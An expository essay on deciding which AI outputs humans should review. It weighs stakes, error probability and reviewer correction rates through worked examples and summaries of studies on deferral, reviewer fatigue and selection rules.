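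The table of the clerk's work gives each kind of output a fixed review time, but the clerk could look for longer or shorter. Suppose a set of outputs have the same expected loss, and count the expected loss from one of them as one unit. Reviewers catch 5% of errors in 2 minutes, 50% in 10 minutes and 60% in 20 minutes. With 100 minutes to spend, the results are:

| Minutes per review | Share of errors caught | Outputs reviewed | Units of error caught |
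|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 60% | 5 | 3 |

Ten-minute reviews catch twice as much as two-minute ones, although they reach only a fifth as many outputs. A firm that aimed to review as many outputs as possible would choose the worst of the three depths. A likely reason is that the reviewer spends the first few minutes finding the right documents and working out what the output should say.

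The second ten minutes add only 10 percentage points, or one point a minute, compared with five points a minute for the first ten. If the stakes are equal, the firm should give every output ten minutes before it gives any of them twenty. With only six outputs, it would spend 60 minutes on ten-minute reviews and the other 40 on a second ten minutes for four of them, for a total of 3.4 units. But if one output has more than five times the expected loss of the others, its second ten minutes are worth more than another output's first ten.

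*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a general problem of dividing human effort between cases, where effort can be minutes or the number of people who look at a case. The researchers studied eye photographs that doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and an AI system on about 4%. Dividing the cases between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The AI system made no errors on about 40% of the photographs. If it graded that 40% alone, each remaining photograph could have about 1.7 times as many doctors for the same total effort. The doctors replaced the AI system on their cases and did not review its answers, so the figures show the benefit of concentrating effort but not what errors a review would catch.

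### Why a quick look can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When someone has a limited number of actions to choose from, each action is usually best for a range of beliefs. If their belief is well inside one of those ranges, a finding that moves it only slightly doesn't change what they do.

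For example, the online shop releases drafts that are less than 10% likely to be wrong. Suppose a draft has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a quick glance leaves the reviewer uneasy about 20% of wrong drafts and 12% of correct ones. If the reviewer is uneasy, the estimated chance of error rises to only about 8%, so the shop releases the draft either way and the glance has no value. A warning would change the decision only if it were more than 2.1 times as likely for a wrong draft as for a correct one.

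The result holds only if the shop already prefers either releasing or withholding, and only if all the findings are weak. At an error probability of exactly 10%, the shop has no preference, so even slight unease is useful. A two-minute look that catches 5% of errors outright is also worth something, because the reviewer can act on each error it reveals. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) adds that Radner and Stiglitz considered only cases with a finite number of possible findings. It also quotes the economists Hector Chade and Edward Schlee, who argued in 2002 that there should be a rich class of problems in which information has diminishing returns from the start.

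Radner and Stiglitz recognised that the result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far the information is expected to move a person's beliefs, and lets the person choose the most useful information of each quantity. The first small amount then always has positive value, and returns never increase, because a small amount of information can be a small chance of a decisive answer. For example, the shop could check one draft in twenty thoroughly instead of glancing at all twenty. If the information instead comes in its least useful form, the first small amount is worthless for almost any starting belief.

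A firm can choose how thorough its reviews are, so it can usually avoid reviews too brief to be useful by checking fewer outputs more carefully. However, Whitmeyer measures a review by how much it changes beliefs, not by how many minutes it takes. In Lijo's search model, the first minute of a review is the most productive, which would favour short reviews of many outputs. A firm can test which pattern fits its own work by planting known errors in outputs and seeing how many reviewers catch in reviews of different lengths.

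### Outputs that lose value while they wait

Waiting for review can be costly even when the output is correct. For the shop, the working formula gave a net value of €0.07 for checking a draft with a 5% chance of error. If holding the answer for two hours costs the shop €0.10 in goodwill, it should send the answer unreviewed.

If the firm releases outputs before reviewing them, the wrong ones can cause losses while they wait for review. Suppose a wrong price on a website loses money at a steady rate for ten hours, until the next update. A review after four hours can avert at most 60% of the loss. The manager should use the loss that will still be avoidable when the reviewer reaches the output, not the full L.

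Urgency also affects the order of reviews. Suppose it is 11:50 and the clerk has two ten-minute reviews to do. One is worth €100 at any time today, and the other is worth €60 only if the clerk finishes it by noon. Doing the €60 review first captures the value of both, whereas following the ranking captures only €100.

When outputs lose value steadily, the clerk should start with the one that has the highest cost of delay per minute of review. Suppose a contract loses €30 for each hour it waits and takes 30 minutes to review, while a quote loses €10 an hour and takes 5 minutes. Reviewing the contract first costs €5 because the quote waits half an hour. Reviewing the quote first costs €2.50 because the contract waits five minutes. Value per minute still determines which outputs the clerk reviews, and this rule determines only their order.

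### Limits on each reviewer's workload

A firm with several reviewers also has to decide who checks what. Suppose a contract and an invoice each have an expected loss of €100 from errors, and two clerks, Ana and Ben, have time for one review each. Ana would correct 90% of errors in the contract and 80% in the invoice. Ben would correct 80% in the contract and 20% in the invoice. The most valuable single review is Ana's check of the contract, which saves an expected €90, but Ben's check of the invoice then adds only €20, for a total of €110. If Ben checks the contract and Ana the invoice, each review saves €80, for a total of €160, so the contract should go to Ben even though Ana is better at checking it.

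Research on *learning to defer*, in which an AI system learns when to pass a decision to a person, often ignored limits on how many cases each person can handle. A system that sent each case to the best available expert could send them all to the same one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that limits how many cases each person gets in a batch, such as a day's work. The method estimates how likely each person is to decide each case correctly, then searches for the best assignment of the whole batch within those limits. It can learn from records in which only one person decided each case, whereas earlier methods generally needed every expert's decision on every training case.

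The researchers tested the method on applications for bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. The researchers generated the analysts' errors by formula, so the test shows that the method can exploit differences between reviewers, but not how large those differences are in a real fraud team.

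### Tired reviewers

Later work dropped the assumption that a reviewer is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning, so their false alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. If the false alarm rate of the shop's reviewer rose in the same proportion, from 5% to about 8%, the value of checking a draft with a 5% chance of error would fall from €0.22 to €0.19, just below the €0.20 the check costs.

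Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks in an image-labelling project but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of their session. They chose these nine because of the decline, so the finding shows that such drops occur but not how common they are.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that counts how many cases a person has already handled before passing them another. In the paper's simulations, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls, in one example from 100% towards 70%. During training, the penalty for passing cases to people increases whenever the system exceeds its limit on human work, so the penalty acts much like a cutoff value. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods for the same amount of human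 work, but it was tested on simulated people who tired in the way the researchers had assumed.

Mou and colleagues' system sends a reviewer fewer cases when their recent decisions become less accurate, without assuming a particular pattern of fatigue. It beat standard methods in three tests with simulated reviewers, including one test that used accuracy curves from real image labellers. In practice, a firm often learns whether a review was right only days later, if at all. The system also gets no new evidence about a reviewer while it is sending them no cases.

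When reviewers tire, each review not only takes time but also makes later reviews less reliable, so the cutoff should be higher than it would be for a reviewer who never tired. The clerk should check the contracts early in the day unless something else is urgent. To find out when accuracy drops, the firm can plant errors at different hours. If the clerk catches far fewer of them after three hours, the manager can schedule a break or other work at that point.

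## How the choice differs from stakes-only and uncertainty-only selection

Ranking outputs by the value of review requires three estimates for each output: stakes (L), error probability (p) and correction probability (q). Simpler rules need only one or two. *Stakes-only selection* reviews the outputs with the largest L, and *uncertainty-only selection* reviews those the AI system is least sure of. *Expected-loss selection* reviews those with the largest p × L. For simplicity, this comparison assumes that every review takes the same time.

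### When the rules agree

A simpler rule gives the same ranking as the full formula if the factors it leaves out are equal for all outputs.

| Rule | Ranks by | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes-only | L | p × q is equal for all outputs |
| Uncertainty-only | The system's doubt | L and q are equal, and errors in either direction cost the same |
| Expected-loss | p × L | q is equal for all outputs |

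The online shop's drafts don't meet the condition about direction, because wrongly releasing a draft costs €9 and wrongly withholding one costs only €1. A perfect review is therefore worth more for a draft with a 10% chance of being wrong than for one with a 50% chance, but uncertainty-only selection would review the 50% draft first.

Studies commonly assume that q is equal. For example, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which studies thresholds for sending an AI system's decisions to people, treats reviewers as always right. It presents this as a deliberate simplification, to keep reviewer error from obscuring the effects of the threshold and the budget.

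The conditions in the table are stricter than necessary. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied systems in which one AI model answers first and passes some questions to a second model that uses more compute. They show that passing on the answers the first model is least sure of works as well as the best possible rule if ranking questions by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by expected improvement. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally accurate on every question. It may not hold if the second model is a specialist, or if some questions have such unreliable answers that no model can beat chance. It may also not hold for human review if the reviewers are specialists, such as people who know tax law but not engineering.

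With a fixed review budget, how a rule ranks outputs matters less than which outputs it selects. If a firm has time for 100 reviews, any rule that picks the same 100 outputs as the full formula does equally well.

Because the value is a product, the factor that varies by the largest ratio affects the ranking most. Suppose the stakes, L, range from €10 to €10,000, while p ranges only from 4% to 6% and q from 0.7 to 0.9. The largest p × q is then less than twice the smallest, so ranking by L alone can misorder two outputs only if their stakes are within a factor of two of each other.

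Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, derive a similar product for a related problem. An AI system has scored several aspects of a document, such as the originality of a research paper, and a person has time to judge only some of them. Under a linear model, the value of asking about an aspect depends on how much the person's judgement could still differ from what the AI score predicts, multiplied by how much that difference matters to the final decision. A large gap between human and AI scores therefore does not by itself justify a review. If the AI scores are always two points too high, for example, asking a person adds little, because subtracting two points corrects them.

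### One batch of 1,000 outputs

Suppose a firm's AI system produces 1,000 outputs in a day and the reviewers have time for 100.

| Output | Number | L | p | q | Expected loss per output | Value of each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 50 | €10,000 | 1% | 0.5 | €100 | €50 |
| Financial summaries | 100 | €2,000 | 10% | 0.8 | €200 | €160 |
| Forecasts | 50 | €3,000 | 40% | 0.05 | €1,200 | €60 |
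| Ambiguous tags | 100 | €10 | 50% | 0.9 | €5 | €4.50 |
| Routine replies | 700 | €20 | 5% | 0.9 | €1 | €0.90 |

The system tags messages that could belong in more than one category. The next table shows what each way of choosing would achieve on average.

| Selection | Outputs reviewed | Errors corrected | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes-only | 50 contracts, 50 forecasts | 1.25 | €5,500 |
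| Uncertainty-only | 100 tags | 45 | €450 |
| Expected-loss | 50 forecasts, 50 summaries | 5 | €11,000 |
| Value-of-review | 100 summaries | 8 | €16,000 |
| Random | 100 picked by chance | About 8.6 | About €2,258 |

Stakes-only selection correctly skips the 800 tags and replies, but uses half the budget on contracts that are 99% likely to be right. On average, reviewers would have to check 200 contracts to avert one loss. L varies far more than p or q across the whole batch, but variation in L among outputs that no sensible rule would review doesn't help the firm choose. Among the three types of output that compete for the budget, L varies only fivefold, while p varies 40-fold and q 16-fold.

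Uncertainty-only selection averts only a fifth as much loss as random selection, even though reviewers correct about five times as many errors with it as with any other method. A manager who counted only corrected errors would therefore think it the best method. But correcting a tag saves only €10, while correcting a summary saves €2,000.

In this example the system's doubts are accurate, but in practice a system can be confident and wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which AI answers to financial questions people should review. When people could review 20% of the answers, methods that relied on uncertainty in the model's output caught between 7% and 25% of its confident errors. Random selection would catch about 20%. Methods that measured the model's internal state caught between 26% and 40%.

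Expected-loss selection comes closest to the best result. It falls €5,000 short because it selects 50 forecasts, whose reviews are worth €60 each, instead of the other 50 summaries, whose reviews are worth €160 each.

Lonkar points out that no single confidence threshold is best for items that differ in loss, review cost and reviewer effectiveness, so the firm also can't choose well by setting one threshold for everything. If a review costs €20, a contract is worth checking when its error probability is above 0.4%, a summary when it is above 1.25%, and a forecast when it is above about 13%. Checking a tag isn't worth €20 even if the tag is certainly wrong.

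### Why the forecasts need another remedy

The forecasts account for €60,000 of the batch's €86,200 expected loss, or about 70%, yet reviewing all 50 would avert only €3,000. A reviewer can catch an arithmetic error in a forecast of next quarter's sales, but usually has little information about that quarter that the AI system lacked.

The people or outputs that would benefit most from help are often not the ones at greatest risk. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) describes a field experiment that encouraged students to renew their financial aid. In one of the paper's models, encouragement has the largest effect on students with a middling chance of renewing and a smaller effect on those very unlikely to renew.

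Changing the default may be the cheapest remedy for the forecasts. If the firm withheld all 50, it would avoid the €60,000 expected loss but give up the benefit of the 30 or so that are right. Withholding them takes no reviewer time and is better than releasing them unreviewed unless a correct forecast is worth more than €2,000. The firm could also reduce L by giving a range instead of a single figure, so that clients rely on the forecast less.

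The firm could instead raise q by showing reviewers customers' advance orders, which the AI system had not used. Reviewers might then correct 20% of wrong forecasts, up from 5%. Each review would be worth €240, and the forecasts would move to the top of the queue.

A list sorted by expected loss is still useful for deciding where to improve the AI system or change the default, but the manager shouldn't use it to assign reviewers without considering what the reviewers can correct.

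### The case for the simpler rules

Stakes-only selection needs five estimates for this batch, one for each type of output, while the full formula needs fifteen. The stakes-only rule is also easier to explain and audit. A client can understand "we check the largest contracts first", and an auditor can compare the contract values with the review log. An auditor checking q has to examine how often particular employees corrected particular kinds of error.

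Ease of calculation is a weaker argument, because a firm can turn all three factors into points and add them. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes how to build scoring rules with only a few variables and small whole-number weights. To score the value of review, the firm could give each factor one point per doubling, rounded to the nearest whole number. A contract would get 13 points for L, −7 for p and −1 for q, or 5 in total. The summaries would score 8, the forecasts 7, the tags 2 and the replies 0. These totals rank the outputs in the correct order.

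The more serious argument is that the estimates may be wrong. According to *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026), giving all variables equal weight can predict better than estimating their weights if data are scarce and the errors in the estimates exceed the real differences. Similarly, a firm that treats q as equal for all outputs ignores real differences between them, but it also avoids acting on differences that come only from estimation error.

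*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) compares two models for choosing whom to show an advertisement. The data covered almost 14 million users, 85% of whom had been picked at random to see it. The first model estimated how much the advertisement changed each user's chance of responding. The second predicted only who would respond without seeing it. The second model chose targets at least as well, even though the first had more than six times as much training data. The users most likely to respond anyway were also the ones the advertisement influenced most, and their responses were easier to predict than the advertisement's effect.

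Fernández-Loría and Provost list three conditions that favour the simpler kind of model. Applied to review, they would favour expected-loss selection when:

- outputs with a high expected loss also tend to have a high value of review;
- the firm can estimate expected loss much more accurately than the value of review;
- the firm uses the score only to rank outputs.

The forecasts don't meet the first condition. The third condition matters when a manager decides how much reviewer time to buy. A manager who treated expected loss as the value of review would pay up to €1,200 to check a forecast, for a benefit of €60.

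Evidence from social programmes also suggests that the quality of the estimates determines which rule is better. Public agencies often help the people at highest risk first, because it is easier to predict who will do badly than who will benefit. Sharma and Wilder's *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compared the two approaches using five randomised trials, including trials of grants to poor families, job training and smaller school classes. Choosing people by predicted benefit was clearly better than choosing them by risk in only one trial, the one on class sizes. But when the ranking used people's actual outcomes, to simulate accurate predictions, choosing by benefit was significantly better in all five.

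Some managers may want to check the most dangerous outputs first on principle, even where review rarely helps. Sharma and Wilder tested a similar preference for helping people at higher risk. Where predictions of benefit were useful, choosing people by risk was usually better than choosing by predicted benefit only if the policymaker gave someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th.

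These trials concerned people, and nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without help. A firm can learn about q more easily by planting errors, so the case for ignoring q is strongest before the firm has tried this.

### How a wrong estimate reverses the result

Suppose the firm believes that reviewers correct 5% of wrong forecasts, but the true figure is 20%. Nothing else in the batch changes.

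| Selection | Loss averted if q for forecasts is 0.05 | Loss averted if it is really 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes-only | €5,500 | €14,500 |
| Expected-loss | €11,000 | €20,000 |
| Value-of-review, using q = 0.05 | €16,000 | €16,000 |

With the wrong estimate of q, the value-of-review rule still picks the 100 summaries and averts €4,000 less than expected-loss selection. With the correct q of 0.20, it would pick the same outputs as expected-loss selection and also avert €20,000. If the true q were about 0.13, the value-of-review rule with the wrong estimate would do as well as expected-loss selection. If the true q were above about 0.23, it would do worse than even stakes-only selection.

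Park and colleagues found a similar reversal when they tested their own score, which also depends on how easily reviewers can repair each kind of error. They calculated ease of repair by multiplying two assumed figures between 0 and 1. When they added 0.2 to each figure, their score did slightly worse than ranking by risk alone. At equal risk, the change raises the score of a mistaken conclusion from 0.6 to about 1.3, while a wrong number stays at 1.0 because its figures are already at the maximum. Mistaken conclusions then rank above wrong numbers, even though the test counted every wrong number as repairable and every mistaken conclusion as unrepairable.

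Rough classes for q can fail too. If the firm used only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it would put the forecasts at 0.2 and value each review at €240. It would then review the forecasts before the summaries, which would avert only €11,000 in losses if the forecasts' true q is 0.05. This firm needs another class for errors that reviewers almost never correct.

If the firm instead starts with the same q for every output, it can update q with the formula that combines a class's error rate with a starting estimate. Suppose the starting estimate is 0.5 and counts as much as four planted errors. If reviewers correct none of ten errors planted in forecasts, q falls to 2/14, or about 0.14. Reviewing a forecast is still worth about €171, more than the €160 for a summary. If they correct one of twenty, q falls to 3/24, or 0.125, and the value drops to €150, so the firm reviews the summaries first.

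### Estimating only what could change the choice

The firm can also avoid unnecessary estimates by using the simpler scores, L and p × L, as upper limits on the value of review.

Suppose the firm already knows that reviewing each of the 100 summaries is worth €160. It can rule out the tags and replies from their stakes alone, because even a review that was sure to correct an error would save at most €20. It can rule out the contracts without estimating q, because their expected loss is only €100 each. For the remaining outputs, the forecasts, the firm needs to find out whether q is above or below 0.13.

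*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (2024) recommends choosing whom to target with an intervention by keeping the existing predictive score and adjusting it with experimental data on the intervention's effects. A firm that already ranks outputs by expected loss could likewise keep its scores and multiply them by q for the few types of output where planted errors show that reviewers do unusually well or badly.

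## What experiments comparing selection rules have found

If every review takes the same time and the estimates of p, q and L are correct, the value-of-review rule necessarily gives the best ranking. Experiments are useful for finding out how well the rule performs when the estimates are imperfect. Park and colleagues tested a score with all three factors on finished AI answers. Other researchers have tested scores with some of the factors, or applied the same reasoning to related problems, such as which questions an agent should ask its user.

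### Errors that are easy to repair and errors that do harm

Park and colleagues built 720 answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and one of scientific claims with their evidence. They made half of the answers wrong by introducing five kinds of error, and added correct answers in a matching style so that a ranking couldn't succeed just by picking long or assertive answers.

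One experiment ranked answers by the product of estimated risk, ease of repair and impact, and compared this with ranking them by the same risk estimate alone. Each ranking selected 20% of the answers, or 144. Fixed rules determined which of the selected errors were repairable. For example, a wrong number counted as repairable if the source contained the right one. The results are averages over 32 runs.

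| Ranking | Wrong answers left unreviewed | Wrong answers left after repair | Severity-weighted errors left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% | – |
| Risk only | 60.5% | 88.1% | 54.9% |
| Risk × ease of repair × impact | 60.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% |

The two scores left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed because neither could have done much better. With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, at least 60% of the errors had to go unreviewed, and nearly every answer that either score selected was wrong. The full score selected about 102 errors that the rules could repair. The risk score selected about 43, only slightly more than the 32 or so that random selection would have found.

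The full score did worse on the severity-weighted measure, which counts each unreviewed error in proportion to its impact. It did worse because the most harmful errors in this test were also hard to repair. The last column of the next table comes from one run.

| Kind of error | Ease of repair | Impact | Product | Reviewed under the full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 56 of 60 |
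| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 13 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 30 of 60 |
| Mistaken conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 45 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 0 of 60 |

Under the full score, 86 of the 144 reviews went to the two mildest kinds of error. Seventy-five mistaken conclusions were not reviewed, and neither was any answer that distorted the scope of its evidence.

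Whether this is a fault depends on what reviewers can do with an error they can't repair. The severity-weighted measure counts every reviewed error as harmless, which is right if reviewers can withhold any wrong answer they recognise. In that case q is about the same for all five kinds of error, and selecting by the risk score prevents more harm. The after-repair measure doesn't count the benefit of withholding an answer. If reviewers can only repair, the full score is better even when errors are weighted by severity. All the repairable errors have an impact of 1 or 2, so the 43 repairs made under the risk score remove at most 86 points of impact, while the 102 made under the full score remove at least 102. A firm that uses such a score should therefore replace ease of repair with q, which also includes the chance that the reviewer stops the output.

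The two measures don't always conflict. In a smaller test with 200 answers, Park and colleagues used an AI model's risk estimates. Adding both other factors lowered the share of errors left after repair from 75.0% to 72.0%, and the severity-weighted share left unreviewed from 68.8% to 64.3%. Adding only ease of repair lowered the share left after repair further, to 64.0%, but raised the severity-weighted share to 77.4%.

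In the main test, the full score left fewer errors after repair at every budget from 5% to 40%. The result held when the researchers made wrong answers rarer, which matters because few firms would use a system that is wrong half the time. When 5% of answers were wrong, the full score left 55.1% of the errors after repair, compared with 63.2% for the risk score.

However, the researchers set the ease of repair and the impact by hand for each kind of error, and their rules for counting repairs also depended largely on the kind of error. The test therefore shows that knowing which errors are repairable is useful, but not that a firm can find this out. With the shift of 0.2 described earlier, the full score lost its advantage, leaving 88.8% of errors after repair, compared with 88.1% for the risk score. Random changes of up to 0.2 had less effect, and the full score still did better in 94.3%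 of trials.

The full score's estimate of the kind of error also depended partly on the answer's wording. Rewording the answers to remove these cues cut its advantage over the risk score from 16.5 to 7.7 percentage points, mostly because the risk score did better. The errors were also synthetic, and no person reviewed the answers. A real reviewer might miss a wrong number that the rules counted as repaired, or rewrite a mistaken conclusion that they counted as beyond repair.

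### Stakes alone against stakes and likely error

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used real human judgements and real sums of money to estimate how much of $126.4 billion in grants to universities was for research. US foundations and charities describe each grant on their tax forms in a few words, such as "Cancer research" or "General support". A rule-based classifier and three language models labelled all 121,070 different descriptions, and three people labelled a sample of 651.

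Some descriptions cover far more money than others. The one-word description "Education" covers $13.9 billion. An obvious rule is therefore to give each description a chance of human review proportional to the money it covers, a form of stakes-only selection. The alternative multiplies the money by the predicted size of the machines' error. To compare the two, Koomullil replayed the process on the human labels, revealing a label only when a rule selected it.

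After 100 labels, the typical error in the estimated total was 42% smaller when selection also considered the machines' likely error. This comparison includes the labels used to train the method's error predictor. The reduction was smaller, between 9% and 36%, when a single reader's or the majority's answers replaced the labels that the three people had agreed on. The reduction almost disappeared with one extreme setting of the predictor.

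When the predictions were not calibrated, selecting by money and predicted error did worse than selecting by money alone. Giving every description a minimum chance of selection reduced this loss but did not remove it. This supports the earlier argument for using simpler rules when the estimates may be wrong.

The problem differs from ordinary review in two ways. The aim was to estimate a total, so a label that confirmed the machines' answer was still useful, whereas a review that finds no error averts no loss. The human label was also treated as the truth, so the comparison provides no evidence about q. Koomullil counted labels, not reading time, so the method's advantage per minute is unknown.

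Money may also be too narrow a measure of stakes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, 2022) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service selects tax returns for audit, using anonymised taxpayer records and audits from 2010 to 2014. Replacing simpler models with more flexible classification models shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. A model that predicts only whether a return is wrong does not distinguish a $500 error from a $50,000 one, so it may not select the returns with the largest errors.

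But Black found that a narrow focus on return on investment can make the distribution of audits between income groups less fair. Value per minute of reviewer time is also a return on investment, so a firm that uses AI for decisions about people should check which groups its ranking selects for review and which it leaves out.

### Three aspects of a paper instead of ten

Tan and colleagues used 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2019 and 2021 to test their rule for choosing which aspects of a document people should judge. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the quality of the evidence. The rule then selected some of these aspects for human judgement, and a statistical model predicted the paper's average reviewer score from the AI scores and the human judgements.

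The table gives the average error of these predictions, in points on the reviewers' ten-point scale, when GPT-5-mini provided the AI scores.

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's own overall score | 1.87 |
| Prediction from its ten aspect scores | about 0.70 |
| Its aspect scores and three human judgements | 0.475 |
| Human judgements of all ten aspects | 0.481 |

On its own, the AI model recommended accepting far too many papers, including 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had rejected. But its aspect scores combined with three human judgements predicted the result as well as ten human judgements did. With scores from two other AI models, the error was within 0.004 and 0.013 points of the error from full human review.

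The rule multiplies an aspect's relevance to the final score by the remaining uncertainty about the human judgement. Choosing aspects by relevance alone was significantly worse than choosing them at random in 11 of 18 set-ups. Reviewing an aspect that has a large effect per point on the final score can waste a reviewer's time if reviewers nearly always judge it the same way or the AI score already predicts their judgement.

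Another rule chose the aspects on which the AI model and the reviewers were likely to disagree most. When it chose two aspects, its error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than that of the rule with both factors. A large disagreement may be a constant bias that a formula can subtract.

The best rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed checklist of those three therefore did exactly as well. Letting the choice vary with each paper's AI scores raised the error by 0.010 to 0.028 points. Once the formula had produced a good checklist for this task, nobody needed to calculate anything for individual papers. A firm with stable types of output might likewise use the value of review to write a short list of types to check.

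In Tan and colleagues' experiment, an AI model extracted the "human" judgements of single aspects from reviews that people had already written. The same reviews supplied the scores to predict, which probably inflated the results. In a stricter test, the judgements came from one reviewer and the score from the paper's other reviewers. Adding human judgements of three aspects then closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using only AI scores and adding all ten human judgements, compared with 94% to 98% in the original test.

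Even if three judgements are nearly as informative as ten, they may not take much less time, because a reviewer has to read the paper before judging any aspect of it. The researchers make no claim about hours saved. They also predicted scores that reviewers had given in the past, so an accurate prediction would repeat any bias in those scores.

Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics and social impact, so the human judgements of that aspect hardly varied and the best rule never chose it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such aspects, whatever value the formula gives them. Doing so for ethics took one extra judgement per paper and changed the average error by at most about 0.007 points. The building-supplies firm similarly set aside time for required reviews before ranking the rest.

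### Agents that ask their users questions

Dong and colleagues tested their question-asking agents on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, predicting which flight a traveller would prefer, and buying a product from a vague request. Before asking a question, the agent estimated how likely each possible answer was and how much that answer would improve the final choice. It asked only if the best question's estimated value was above a set threshold.

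The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the agent's confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tuned these for each task and cost, while their own method needed no tuning. They report that it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The next table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal games and diagnoses, where a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

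| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule did clearly worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, the best alternative was never to ask, and the agent did worse because it asked anyway. With correct probabilities, the rule should do at least as well on average as never asking, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The loss suggests that the agent overestimated how much its questions would help. The researchers found that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for illnesses.

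The count of 18 is also somewhat inflated, because it treats a few narrow losses as matches. For example, with GPT-4.1 on the same mixture of tasks, at a cost of 0.01, the rule scored 14.14 and always asking up to 20 questions scored 14.40. The size of the gains is uncertain too. The largest gain in the table is 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05, but an appendix gives scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model, tasks and cost, a gain of only 0.26.

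Two examples show why a single confidence threshold is a poor rule when stakes differ. In the diagnosis task, a 90% threshold would have made the agent stop after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis. With the value-of-information rule, the agent asked 13 questions and reached the right one. In the animal game, the same threshold required 17 questions. With the value-of-information rule, the agent stopped after eight because a better guess was worth at most 1 point, and its answer was correct.

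Asking a user differs from reviewing an output in several ways. A reviewer can be wrong about whether an invoice is correct, but a traveller is the authority on which flight they prefer, so the agent's rule doesn't need q. The agent can also choose what to ask and follow up on the answer, while the question in a review is fixed. Dong and colleagues set a penalty for each question, so questions for one task didn't use up time that another task needed. This makes the experiment closest to reviewing each output whose value exceeds a published cutoff. The researchers chose the penalty themselves and did not measure how much an interruption burdens people.

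### Doubt, predicted error and who does better

In their 2019 study of eye photographs, Raghu and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which cases should go to the doctors and which to the AI system.

The simplest method sent doctors the photographs the AI system was least sure about, those where its estimated probability of serious disease was closest to 50%. The other method used two more neural networks, one to predict the AI system's errors and one to predict the doctors'. It sent doctors the photographs on which they had the largest predicted advantage over the AI system, or the smallest predicted disadvantage.

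Both methods did better than giving every case to the AI system or every case to doctors, and predicting both kinds of error did better than using doubt alone. The safest 35% of photographs contained no AI errors when ranked by doubt, compared with the safest 44% when ranked by the predicted difference, so the AI system could handle about a quarter more cases without a mistake under the second ranking.

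The network predicted doctors' errors only crudely, because it had learned only to predict when doctors would disagree with one another. When the researchers sorted the photographs by the errors that doctors and the AI system actually made, the results were much better still. Nobody can do that in practice, but it shows that better predictions would help. Doctors were less likely to be wrong than the AI system on only about 5% of the photographs, so the predictions had to pick out a small group.

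Simple signals can work well when the only goal is to find errors. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons in which people rated two AI systems on four criteria and chose an overall winner. A formula that weighted the criteria equally produced 26,710 verdicts. In 487 of them, the formula's winner was the system the person had judged the loser. The researchers picked out the 2,222 verdicts where a different weighting could have removed the winner's lead. These were 8.3% of the verdicts but contained 263 of the 487 errors, or 54%.

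Models trained to predict errors did about as well with the same number of reviews. These models did better when naming a winner where the person had seen a tie also counted as an error. Pan and colleagues note that they counted errors placed in the review queue, not errors that anyone corrected. They also gave every error the same weight, so their result supports a simple estimate of p but doesn't address L or q.

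### The missing field trial

Across these experiments, combining factors usually worked better than using one when the added estimates were good. The advantage disappeared when Park and colleagues inflated the ease of repair, when Koomullil used uncalibrated predictions, and when questions were expensive for the agents Dong and colleagues tested. Tan and colleagues' fixed checklist suggests that a firm can sometimes get the formula's benefit without scoring every output separately.

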